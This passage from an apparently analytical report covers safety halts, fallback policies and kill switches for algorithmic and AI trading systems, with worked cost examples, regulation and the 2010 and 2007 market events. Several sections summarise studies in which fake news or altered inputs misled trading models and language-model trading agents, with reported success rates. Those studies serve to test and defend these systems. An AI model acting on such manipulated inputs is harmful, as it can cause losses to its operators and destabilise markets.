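| Switch to a fallback policy | Trades chosen by the distrusted model | The fallback's own mistakes and the positions it inherits |

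### What the firm still holds

A ban on new positions costs little, but the existing portfolio can lose as much as before. The ban must also block orders that add risk while allowing those that reduce it. A firm must buy to close a short position, for example, so a ban on all buying would prevent it from doing so. The ban can also leave trades half finished. Suppose a strategy buys one oil share and sells another short to profit from the gap between their prices. If the ban starts when only the purchase has gone through, the firm is left with an unhedged bet on one share.

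Market makers quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and earn the difference. Cancelling the quotes stops other traders from exploiting outdated prices, but the market maker keeps its inventory. If it holds 50,000 shares at $40, a 5% fall costs it $100,000 even with no orders in the market. It also loses its cheapest way to reduce that inventory, which is selling through its own quotes.

A halt can be worse for an options dealer, because options hedges need constant adjustment. Suppose a dealer has sold options and holds enough shares to offset small price moves. For each dollar the share price rises, the dealer needs 1,000 more shares to stay hedged. If trading stops and the price rises by $10, the dealer loses about ½ × 1,000 × 10² = $50,000. Adjusting the hedge after every $1 rise would reduce the loss to about $500 each time, or $5,000 in total. A halt should therefore exempt hedging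 orders if the model behind them is still reliable.

A firm that holds shares can hedge by selling stock index futures, which is usually faster than selling the shares. If the portfolio's returns have a correlation of 0.9 with the index, the best hedge leaves √(1 − 0.9²) = 44% of the volatility. But the firm sizes the hedge using past data, which may no longer apply. If the correlation drops to 0.6 while the volatilities stay the same, the same hedge leaves 85% of the volatility. Index futures also do little to reduce the risk of a strategy that buys some shares and shorts an equal amount of others, because it already has little exposure to the market.

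Closing all positions removes the exposure, but only once the trades go through. When circuit breakers halt the whole market, as they did four times in March 2020, nobody can sell.

A fallback policy keeps some strategy running, but the firm has to choose that strategy in advance because it can't assume that a trading agent will adapt by itself. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran an agent built on the language model GPT-5-mini through a flat month, a crash with a quick recovery and a steady rise. Under a fixed policy, the agent relied on the same five measures, such as recent returns and volatility, on at least 90% of days in each period.

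### Turbulence rules in reinforcement-learning traders

Reinforcement learning trains a trading agent by trial and error in a simulated market, with profit as the reward. A common safety rule for these agents uses the turbulence index, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance of today's returns from past returns.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble strategy from 2020 that trades the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Its three agents are named after their learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDPG. Every three months, the agent with the best recent Sharpe ratio takes over trading. If turbulence rises above a threshold, the agent sells all its shares and stops buying until turbulence falls back below that threshold. The table shows results from January 2016 to early May 2020.

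| Strategy | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 70.4% | 1.30 | 9.7% |
| PPO alone | 83.0% | 1.10 | 23.7% |
| A2C alone | 60.0% | 1.12 | 10.2% |
| DDPG alone | 54.8% | 0.87 | 14.8% |
| Dow Jones index | 38.6% | 0.47 | 37.1% |

Yang and colleagues credit the rule with helping the agents survive the crash of March 2020. But all the agents used it, so the results don't show what would have happened without it. Drawdowns under the rule ranged from 9.7% to 23.7%, so the choice of agent mattered. The ensemble used A2C in the first quarter of 2020, and A2C had the smallest drawdown of the three agents.

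The ensemble was also less volatile than the Dow overall, at 9.7% a year against 20.1%. An investor with 48% of their money in the Dow and the rest in cash would have had similar volatility and a maximum drawdown of roughly 20%. Low exposure could therefore explain more than half of the ensemble's drawdown advantage over the index. The turbulence rule may explain some of the rest.

Zou and colleagues used the same shares and period to test an agent that stops trading when turbulence exceeds the 90th percentile of past values. It returned 90.8%, compared with 70.4% for the ensemble, but its largest fall was 46.5%, compared with 15.7%. They also didn't test their agent without the rule. When they changed only the number of past days the agent could see, its largest fall ranged from 24.8% to 58.9%, so the rule doesn't cap losses. These falls aren't comparable with those Yang and colleagues report,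 because Zou and colleagues report a fall of 72.3% for the Dow, about twice the figure Yang and colleagues give.

Zou and colleagues also criticise the ensemble for staying out of the market for long periods, whether prices were falling or rising.

*FinRL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) included the turbulence rule in an open-source framework for building trading agents and retested the ensemble from July 2020 to June 2021. The ensemble returned 52.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.1%, compared with 32.8% and 8.9% for the Dow. The test covered a strong bull market, so it gives little evidence of how the rule works in a crash. In the version that FinRL Contest documents, the rule overrides all of the agent's choices and forces it to sell everything.

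### Testing a safety rule by removing it

Researchers could isolate the rule's effect by running the same agent with and without it. FinRL Contest's *Environments for Stock Trading Task* describes a suitable set-up for comparing simulated markets. It uses one stock, Apple, and keeps the data, agent, training method and random seeds the same.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of test for a different safety rule, a limit on drawdown. The agent learns from examples of expert trading. The researchers varied the limit from 5% to 20% and also removed it. Without a limit, the agent had high returns but a worse Sharpe ratio. Very tight and very loose limits also did worse than moderate ones. This is evidence for a moderate limit on losses, but a turbulence rule responds to unusual returns, so it could perform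 quite differently.

### What selling at the close assumes

Yang and colleagues assume that the agent can sell at the day's closing price, that its orders don't move the market and that each trade costs 0.1% of its value. *FinRL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives users the option of adding the gap between the best bid and offer.

The timing is unrealistic because the turbulence index depends on the day's closing prices, so the agent would have to see the close, calculate the index and sell at that same close. A delay can be expensive. An agent that received an alarm at the last close before 16 March 2020 and sold at the next close would have been exposed to the S&P 500's 12% fall on 16 March.

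The simulated account starts with $1 million and trades shares in very large companies, so it is reasonable to ignore its effect on prices. This would be much less reasonable for a fund a thousand times larger.

The turbulence index also doesn't measure the direction of price moves. Yang and colleagues say the agent should sell everything because "all stock prices will fall", but a sharp rebound can push the index above the threshold just as a crash can. The agent would then sell during the recovery.

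### FineFT's fallback policy

*FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that switches to a more cautious policy instead of selling everything. The system trades cryptocurrency futures with no expiry date on the Binance exchange, using about 300 indicators and positions of up to five times its capital, and makes a decision every five minutes.

The system works as follows:

1. The researchers train seven neural networks to estimate the profit from each possible position. Each training example mainly updates the network that already had the best estimate, so the networks specialise in different conditions.
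2. They divide a later five-month period into five types of market according to the price trend. For each type, they keep the most profitable network and fit a variational autoencoder to the inputs.
3. In live trading, each autoencoder scores how typical the current input is of its market type. The system converts the score into a rank, which is the share of that autoencoder's training inputs that were less typical.
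4. It smooths the ranks over a window of 5 to 20 hours, depending on the coin, and gives recent ones more weight.
5. If the highest of the five smoothed ranks is above a threshold, the network for that market type trades. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

The fallback opens no new positions and closes an existing one only once that trade has fallen 5% from its peak. A losing trade can therefore stay open for some time after the system has stopped relying on its networks.

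Smoothing prevents one strange input from triggering the fallback, but it also delays the fallback when it is needed. For BNB, Binance's own coin, the threshold is 0.37. Suppose the smoothed rank starts at 0.5, each new rank has a weight of 6%, and every new input is less typical than anything in the autoencoder's training data. The smoothed rank then takes five steps, or 25 minutes, to fall below the threshold.

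The thresholds are quite strict. An autoencoder's own training inputs have an average rank of 0.5 by construction, and the threshold is 0.50 for bitcoin and ether and 0.76 for DOT, Polkadot's coin. A market identical to the training data could therefore trigger the fallback often, unless another autoencoder gave it a higher rank. The autoencoders also learn only from January to May 2023 data, although the networks trained on data from 2022. Conditions from 2022 that didn't return in those five months could count as unfamiliar even though the networks were trained on them.

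### What FineFT gained and gave up

Qin and colleagues compared FineFT with 12 other strategies in simulated trading from June to December 2023. The simulation included trading fees and the cost of filling orders from the order book. In the table, the "best rival" for each coin is the other strategy with the highest return.

| Coin | Return, FineFT | Return, best rival | Maximum drawdown, FineFT | Maximum drawdown, best rival |
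|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 86.7% | 15.5% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
| DOT | 18.4% | 220.4% | 21.9% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 48.7% | 17.0% | 48.3% |

On BNB, FineFT returned three percentage points less but cut the maximum drawdown by more than half. On DOT, it missed most of a very large gain, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.08, compared with 3.48 for the best rival.

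However, the best rival is only known afterwards. MacroHFT made 220% on DOT but lost 50% on BNB, 26% on bitcoin and 75% on ether. FineFT was the only one of the 13 strategies to make money on all four coins. These results are a good argument for caution if a firm can't tell in advance which strategy will suit the market.

The DOT result is weak evidence either way, because FineFT changed its position only twice in seven months. Qin and colleagues attribute this to an announcement about Polkadot's future that changed the market for the coin. The high threshold of 0.76 probably contributed too.

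The paper's text overstates the results in its tables. It says FineFT earned the highest profit on two coins, but the table shows this only for bitcoin. It also says FineFT had the lowest risk on all four coins, but one rival had drawdowns of only 4.7% on DOT and 6.1% on ether. That rival took very little risk and lost money on both.

On bitcoin, the system used the fallback policy most of the time, and more often as the test moved further from the training data. A drift detector should behave this way if the market keeps changing, but a firm that never refits its model may therefore end up with a system that hardly trades.

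### How much the fallback helped

Unlike the turbulence studies, Qin and colleagues also ran their system without its safety threshold. This version started well but lost heavily when the market became unfamiliar. All five autoencoders then gave poor scores, so small differences between the scores determined which network traded. The system kept switching networks, and each switch could require a costly change of position. On some coins, it did worse than the best single network.

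The charts show that the threshold reduced losses, but they don't prove that it stopped trading at the right times. A strategy that opens no positions most of the time will usually have smaller drawdowns. A stricter test would compare FineFT with a version that uses the fallback just as often but at random times.

The results for bitcoin also depend on the settings:

| Agents | Loss that closes a trade | Return | Maximum drawdown |
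|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 53.8% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 76.9% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 71.3% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 52.7% | 39.1% |
| 7 | 5% | 59.6% | 37.5% |

A 1% limit closed trades too early, cutting the return without much effect on the drawdown. Qin and colleagues call the system robust to these settings. This is fair for the returns, since every version beat the best rival's 33.4%, but the drawdown with three or seven agents was only slightly better than that rival's 42.6%. Qin and colleagues also report results for only one random seed, so luck in training may explain some of the differences.

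Another test used daily data on S&P 500 futures from November 2017 to August 2022, a period that includes the pandemic crash. FineFT had a smaller maximum drawdown than a standard single-network agent (28.7% versus 35.3%) and a higher return (375% versus 316%).

### The cost of closing out and returning

Suppose a firm holds $10 million of shares when an alarm goes off. Investors trade $200 million of these shares a day, and their daily volatility is 4%. A common rule of thumb for how far an order moves the price is

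price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

which gives 4% × √0.05 = 0.9%. Adding 0.1% for half the gap between the best bid and offer, the firm pays about 1% to sell. If it buys the shares back after volatility has halved, it might pay 0.5%. The table compares flattening with simply holding the shares, first at these costs and then at the 0.1% per trade that Yang and colleagues assume.

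| Price change before the firm buys back | Gain from flattening, realistic costs | Gain from flattening, 0.1% per trade |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | $855,000 | $981,000 |
| No change | −$150,000 | −$20,000 |
| +8% | −$954,000 | −$821,000 |

If the only possible outcomes are a 10% fall and an 8% rise, closing the position pays on average when the chance of a fall is above 53%. If trading costs are only 0.1% per trade, that threshold drops to 46%. A backtest that understates trading costs would therefore recommend closing some positions that are better held.

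Selling more slowly reduces the price impact but leaves the firm exposed for longer. Selling a quarter of the shares immediately and another quarter on each of the next three days saves at most about $90,000 in price impact, while market moves add uncertainty with a standard deviation of about $370,000. Slow selling makes more sense for larger positions, or when the firm has no strong reason to expect a further fall.

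Splitting orders can also help when others are selling. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated 200 language-model trading agents reacting to a news headline. When each agent sold everything in one order, the market crashed in 87% to 93% of runs. When each split its sale into two equal orders, the market crashed in 13% to 17% of runs, and with four it never crashed.

A firm may sensibly close its positions even when it expects to lose money by doing so, because a large enough loss would leave it without the capital to hold on for a recovery. If its position is five times its capital, for example, a 20% fall in the position's value would use up all of that capital.

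### Why the restart threshold should be lower

The turbulence rules in the FinRL framework use the same threshold for stopping and resuming, so the agent repeatedly sells and buys back when the score hovers around it. The crude VIX rule, with its single threshold of 40.74, would have stopped trading four times between March and June 2020 (on 6 March, 15 April, 20 April and 11 June). At 1.5% per round trip, that would have cost 6% of the position.

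Trading costs are a reason to use two thresholds even if the score has no noise. Suppose, as before, that the model gains 5 basis points on a day when it works and loses 30 on a day when it fails. If the chance of failure is p, the model earns an average of 5 − 35p basis points a day. Suppose also that closing the position costs 10 basis points, rebuilding it costs another 10, and current conditions will last ten days, after which being in or out of the market is equally good.

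If the firm is in the market, closing the position pays only if it avoids an expected loss of more than 10 basis points:

10 × (35p − 5) > 10, so p > 17%

If the firm is out of the market, rebuilding the position pays only if the expected gain is more than 10 basis points:

10 × (5 − 35p) > 10, so p < 11%

Higher trading costs call for a wider gap between the thresholds for stopping and resuming. In the example with lower costs, the firm should stop when the chance of failure is above 17%, resume when it is below 11%, and leave things as they are in between. If each trade costs 40 basis points, the firm should stop above 26% and resume below 3%. The firm then has to find the scores that correspond to these probabilities.

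The restart rule also needs a score with a fixed reference, because a turbulence index that keeps adding recent days to its history can fall below the restart threshold while the market is still volatile.

### Missing the rebound

A lower restart threshold avoids repeated trading, but it keeps the firm out of the market for longer. Suppose a share falls from 100 to 85 and the firm sells. Volatility stays high as the price recovers, so the firm doesn't buy back until the price reaches 95. The price then returns to 100. An investor who held on has lost nothing, but the firm's holding is worth 88.1 after costs of 1% to sell and 0.5% to buy.

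Markets sometimes recover quickly, and a system that has cut its positions can miss some of the gains. *EvolveTrade* describes April 2025 as a sharp fall with a V-shaped recovery. Sanderink's gradual rule for AI stocks had this problem because its positions stayed small during the rebound.

Returning in stages is a compromise. If the firm in the example buys back half its position at 88 and half at 95, it ends with 91.6 instead of 88.1. But if the recovery fails after the first purchase, half of its money is exposed to the next fall.

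## Finding the cause, kill switches and the decision to restart

How a firm should return to the market depends on why the alarm went off. A data feed may have broken, someone may have manipulated the inputs, or the market may have changed. The trading model's training data is the problem only in the last case. Selling because of one wrong number in a feed can be expensive. In the earlier example, selling a $10 million portfolio and buying it back cost $150,000 even though prices hadn't changed.

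### Checking the data first

The quickest checks are for impossible values, such as a negative trading volume or a timestamp in the future. Developers need to choose these rules carefully. A rule against negative prices would have rejected real data on 20 April 2020, when US crude oil futures closed below zero.

A price that has stopped updating is harder to recognise, because some gaps are normal. If a share trades every two seconds on average and trades arrive independently, only about one gap in three million lasts longer than 30 seconds. Real trades come in bursts, so the limit on gap length should be based on that share's past gaps at the same time of day. The system should also check whether the exchange has halted trading.

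These checks need to run all the time, because a frozen price produces returns of zero, which can lower the OOD score just as a quiet market does.

A second data source can help show whether the firm's own feed is wrong. If the main feed shows a 12% fall and another supplier shows 0.5%, at least one of them has an error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prices are right, since both suppliers may get them from the same place. Correct prices can also fall without any loss to shareholders, as when a four-for-one share split cuts the price by 75% on every feed.

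Related instruments provide another check. The two oil shares have a correlation of 0.8 and a daily standard deviation of 1% each. If one doesn't move, the other's return has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6%, so a 6% fall is ten standard deviations. That fall could be an error or bad news about the company. The company's options and its listings on other exchanges should react to real news, so they are a better check than a competitor's shares.

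| Likely cause | Second source | Related instruments | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken feed | Disagrees | Normal | Cancel quotes that rely on the feed and switch to a backup |
| False news | Other outlets don't report it | Usually normal | Stop using that input and save a record of it |
| Misleading orders in the order book | Agrees | May not follow | Stop using order-book features and alert compliance staff |
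| Changed market | Agrees | Move too | Cut positions, use the fallback policy or close out |

A second data feed can't reveal misleading orders, because they are real orders and would appear in it too. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) points out that honest and malicious traders receive the same data from an exchange, and that the malicious trader's own orders are part of it.

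The firm may not find the cause within minutes. Doubts about data were one reason traders withdrew in the crash of May 2010. While the firm investigates, it can block new positions and cancel its quotes, since both steps are easy to reverse.

### Small changes that mislead a model

Manipulated inputs may not raise an alarm. Suppose a model's forecast is 0.01 times the sum of 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every feature shifts by 0.2 in the same direction, the forecast moves by 0.2, or two standard deviations. But the Mahalanobis score, usually about 100, rises by only about 4, which is well within its normal variation.

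In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) studied a neural network that forecast the daily returns of eight US companies from past prices and Twitter posts. With full access to the network, they altered the Twitter features to change its forecasts. Every altered value stayed within that feature's historical range, so checking each feature's range would not have detected the changes. They didn't test whether a measure that combines features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would have.

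The table shows the results for Charter Communications when the alterations raised the forecasts. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Buying rule and inputs | Days traded | Average return per trade | Average return per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any forecast gain, original | 40.0% | 0.32% | 0.128% |
| Any forecast gain, altered | 74.7% | 0.17% | 0.127% |
| Large forecast gains only, original | 7.4% | 0.73% | 0.054% |
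| Large forecast gains only, altered | 26.3% | 0.27% | 0.071% |

The extra trades under the first rule earned roughly nothing, so the harm would come from trading costs. At 0.1% per round trip, the daily return would fall from 0.088% to 0.052%. Deza and colleagues write that the total return under the second rule fell to a third, but their figures show this only for the return per trade.

Worse forecasts didn't always reduce profits. For the car-parts maker BorgWarner, alterations that made the network less confident raised its forecast error slightly, but the first rule's return rose from 4.3% to 8.7%. With alterations that made the network more confident, the rule lost 9.6%. A firm that tests its own model this way should measure profit as well as forecast error.

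Other studies found larger losses. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and colleagues with two kinds of neural network trained on share prices from 2006 to 2018. Simulated profits fell steadily as the alterations grew, ending in a loss of about $200,000. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), a simulated attacker misled three trading algorithms on real market data, even when it couldn't see inside the model. Detectors can fail too. In *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a network trained to recognise altered price series failed to notice them.

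Trading agents built on language models also read news, which is easier to fake than prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) surveys tests of such agents. In one, Adversarial News, altering headlines on a single day cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70. In another, AutoRedTrader, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

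Limits on what an agent can do seem to help. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed fake news to two agents for a month. The portfolio of the agent that could adapt its approach freely swung widely, while that of the agent that followed a fixed procedure stayed close to its normal path. The second agent still acted on the fake news, but the news did less damage because the agent kept its portfolio diversified. This supports position limits that apply regardless of the OOD score.

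### Provoking a halt

Someone who knows what triggers a halt could also try to cause one. A rival market maker, for example, would face less competition if the firm withdrew its quotes. The studies above measured changes in forecasts, trades and prices, so they don't show how easy it would be to cause a halt deliberately.

The firm can make it less profitable for other traders to trigger its safeguards deliberately by keeping its thresholds secret and requiring more evidence for costlier responses. One strange input might be enough to cancel quotes for a minute, while closing the whole portfolio would require agreement from a second source and from related markets. But if the second source is slow, this also delays the response to a real crash.

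### What the rules require

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must follow RTS 6, a technical standard set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept the standard after leaving the EU. Article 12 of the UK version, as updated to February 2026, requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

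Cancelling orders doesn't close positions. Article 14 therefore requires plans for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. The economist Jon Danielsson has doubts about relying on kill switches in a crisis.

The US market access rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), doesn't mention a kill switch. The rule was still in force in June 2026, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed amending it to fit the repeal of a separate rule on order prices, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026).

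| | EU and UK standard | US market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Limits on price and size, and a check for duplicates |
| Exposure | Market and credit risk limits | Credit or capital thresholds |
| Monitoring | Real-time alerts within five seconds | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Stopping | Immediate cancellation of all unexecuted orders | Rejection of orders that break the limits |
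| Review | Annual self-assessment | Annual review, with certification by the chief executive |
| Unfamiliar model inputs | No specific check | No specific check |

These controls mostly apply to what the model sends to the market. Suppose a firm limits each order to $1 million, and its model buys $50,000 of shares 200 times in a day at the market price. Every order passes, although the model has built a $10 million position. An exposure limit may stop it, but that limit applies whether or not today's market resembles anything in the model's training data.

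Articles 14 and 16 of the EU and UK standard come closest to an input check. Article 14 requires firms to plan for the "loss or alteration of critical data", which covers a broken feed but not correct data from unusual market conditions. Article 16 requires alerts that help staff notice "unanticipated trading activities", which would catch an unfamiliar input only if it changed the model's trading.

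ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, goes slightly further. It asks firms, when setting order limits, to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on and the risks of signals from more advanced AI. A firm could do this by testing its model on extreme inputs. The briefing also mentions warnings about old data feeds, but as an example of a control for firms that don't trade by algorithm.

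The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. The FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

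The Bank of England calls its approach "technology-agnostic". In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament, deputy governor Breeden (2026) reports that the bank's supervisors discussed overfitting and ongoing model monitoring with the chief risk officers of large firms. Drift detection would fit under model monitoring, but the letter doesn't require it.

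### What must be automatic

The standard's five-second limit for alerts is long for a fast strategy. A system that sends 100 orders a second can send 500 before the alert appears, and another 6,000 if someone takes a minute to read it.

A simple comparison shows when to wait for a person. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, and suppose the person always judges correctly. Responding automatically is better when

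p × loss while waiting > (1 − p) × cost of a needless response

The table uses the earlier detector, whose alarms are right 30% of the time. The market maker loses $2,000 a second when its quotes are wrong, and its staff take a minute to respond. The other firm holds the $10 million portfolio. It loses 30 basis points a day when its model fails, and its staff take ten minutes to respond.

| Response | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of acting automatically |
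|---|---|---|
| Cancel quotes for a minute, at a cost of $500 | $36,000 | $350 |
| Close the portfolio, at a cost of $150,000 | $230 | $105,000 |

The system should cancel the quotes itself, while closing the portfolio can wait for a person. But if the firm has borrowed heavily, a fall during the ten-minute wait could use up its capital. Limits on total loss should therefore be automatic even when the response is expensive. The firm also needs a default for when nobody answers, such as opening no new positions.

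ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader confirms it. A drift alarm could trigger a soft block at a moderate drift score and a hard block at a high one. ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard block. Involving them makes sense for a drift halt too, since a trader whose bonus depends on the strategy has a reason to dismiss the alarm.

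### What the reviewer should see

A score by itself doesn't help much in choosing a response. The reviewer should see:

- the features that raised the score most, with their current values and their range in the training data
- the results of the data checks, including the second source and related instruments
- the firm's positions, open orders and losses so far
- how often the model failed after past alarms with a similar score
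- the estimated cost of each response, including doing nothing

The record of past alarms matters because staff who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore them all, including the few that are likely to be right.

The reviewer also needs to know which inputs the model used for each trade and where they came from. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that only NextFund, among the systems it reviewed, logged the path from evidence to trade. Without such a log, the firm may be unable to tell whether a false headline affected its positions.

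### Restarting after each cause

After a broken feed, the firm should correct the stored data before it restarts trading. Suppose one day's closing price was recorded 12% too low. The data would contain a false 12% fall followed by a false 13.6% rise. If the other 18 days in a 20-day window have a volatility of 1%, these two returns raise the 20-day estimate to about 4.2%. A strategy that scales positions by volatility would trade at about a quarter of its normal size for weeks after the feed was fixed.

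The firm can restart without a manipulated input if the model still works without it. Otherwise the firm has to wait until it can trust the source again.

In either case, staff should first compare the firm's records of orders and positions with those of its exchanges and brokers. RTS 6 requires this comparison, in real time where the other parties provide real-time data. It also requires a system that has shut itself down after too many repeated executions to stay off until a designated person re-enables it, and the same rule would suit a halt caused by drift.

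### Whether to retrain first

If the market has changed, the case for retraining is that only the new data provides evidence about the new conditions. A predictor that competitors have copied may never recover, so waiting for the old market to return may be futile. A system that is never refitted may also spend more and more time on its fallback policy, as FineFT did on bitcoin.

The main argument against retraining is that a few turbulent weeks contain little information. Suppose a model has one feature, with a standard deviation of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.1, and its developers estimate the coefficient from seven calm years of daily data with noise of 1%. The estimate has a standard error of 0.024. They then add 20 crisis days on which the feature is four times its usual size and the noise is 4%.

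The crisis days are about 1% of the data, but they have 15% of the influence on the estimate because the feature's values are so large on those days. The standard error rises to 0.040, so retraining has made the estimate less reliable even though the true relation hasn't changed. Giving noisy days less weight prevents this, but the 20 days then add almost nothing to the estimate. A model that forecasts every minute would collect 7,800 observations in the same period, so retraining quickly is much more reasonable for fast strategies.

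Conditions may also change back. A model refitted at the bottom of a crash may be too cautious in the rebound, as Renaissance's models were in 2020. If the firm hasn't ruled out manipulation, retraining could also fit the model to false data.

Retraining can also stop the alarm without fixing the model, because it adds the crisis days to the detector's reference data. The firm should test the new model on days it wasn't fitted on, and keep measuring how far live data is from the old training data until the new model passes.

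Firms also need to test a retrained model as a changed system. The European Commission's standard requires firms to have clear testing methods before a substantial update, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. The list also includes replacing a data feed and changing alert triggers or kill-switch logic, so a firm that raises its drift threshold to resume trading should test the new threshold too. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

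One compromise is to run the old and retrained models side by side without trading, then restart the better one at a small size. The FCA describes firms that send small pilot trades before a full launch, and others that quickly add new episodes of market stress to their test data. A few weeks of pilot trades can show that the data, orders and positions are correct, but it can take years of results to show that the forecasts work again.

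## What happens when many trading systems withdraw at once

A firm deciding whether to close its positions considers its own trading costs and risk, but not the cost to other firms. In the earlier example, selling $10 million of shares moved their price by 0.9%. If 20 firms each sell that amount after the same alarm, the price would move by 4% under the square-root rule, although the rule is less reliable for such large sales. With only 19 firms selling, it would move by 3.9%, so each firm's sale costs the other 19 about $190,000 in total. Economists call this cost an externality because the firm that causes it doesn't pay it.

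Cancelling quotes also harms other traders. A market maker that stops quoting for a few minutes loses a little income, but everyone who wants to sell during that time has one fewer buyer.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 30 September 2010, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, released their final findings on the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes them in detail.

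Investors were already nervous that day about a possible government default in Europe. By early afternoon, orders waiting to buy E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500, had fallen from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. At 2.32pm, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's algorithm sized its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

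High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The E-mini fell 5% in about four and a half minutes, and by the end only $58 million of buy orders remained.

At 28 seconds past 2.45pm, the futures exchange CME automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of 3.8%.

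The crisis in individual shares then got worse. The fall had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They asked whether the prices were data errors, whether their firms were about to exceed their risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of their trades. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" they hadn't yet heard about, which "their strategies were not designed to handle".

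In effect, these traders suspected that the market was outside the conditions their systems were built for. But the limits they described to investigators covered positions, risk, losses and system capacity, not distance from training data. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) explains that finding the cause might not have kept them in the market, because they couldn't trade on wrong data and didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

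Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and some stopped trading altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could handle only a few securities. Many dealers that usually filled small investors' orders in-house sent them to the exchanges instead, where those orders competed for the few remaining buyers.

Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was surprised that buyers across the whole market couldn't put up $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. The shares rose more than 25% over the next five minutes. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their 2.40pm levels. Some of those trades were at one cent. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2.40pm and 3pm sold within 10% of their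 2.40pm prices.

The mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until 2.51pm while the price of futures rose, so the recovery can't have happened because that seller stopped. Buyers must have returned. CME's pause is designed to give them time to do so, but one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause did not protect individual shares, which kept trading.

### August 2007

In August 2007, the main problem was that funds sold the same positions. Khandani and Lo describe record losses from 6 to 9 August at some of the most successful share funds. The losses were concentrated in quantitative market-neutral funds, which buy some shares and short others so that their returns don't depend on the overall market.

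Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that at least one large portfolio of this kind had been sold off very quickly. The seller was probably a fund or trading desk with several strategies, which may have faced a margin call (a lender's demand for more cash) or decided to cut risk. The resulting losses put pressure on other funds with similar portfolios.

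Suppose two funds each hold $100 million of share A and are short $100 million of share B, with $25 million of capital each. One closes its positions, which pushes A down 2% and B up 2%. The other loses $4 million, or 16% of its capital. If it has a loss limit of 15%, it must also sell A and buy back B, which moves both prices further. If the market index hasn't moved, a drift monitor that tracks only the index would not detect any of this.

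In a follow-up of the same name, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to estimate the timing. They found signs of a small unwind on 1 August, from 10.45am to 11.30am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1pm. Market makers temporarily withdrew capital beginning on 8 August. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, a simple market-making strategy lost money that week, so market makers had good reason to pull back.

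This evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated portfolios, not records of what each fund sold. But it fits the pattern of losses well and shows how one fund's sales can cause losses at others that have no direct dealings with it.

### The choice to run or stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models a crisis as a choice that many investors make at once. Each investor either stays or runs, by selling or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the financial system's resilience. Running pays 0, while staying pays b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one, where c is the cost of holding the position.

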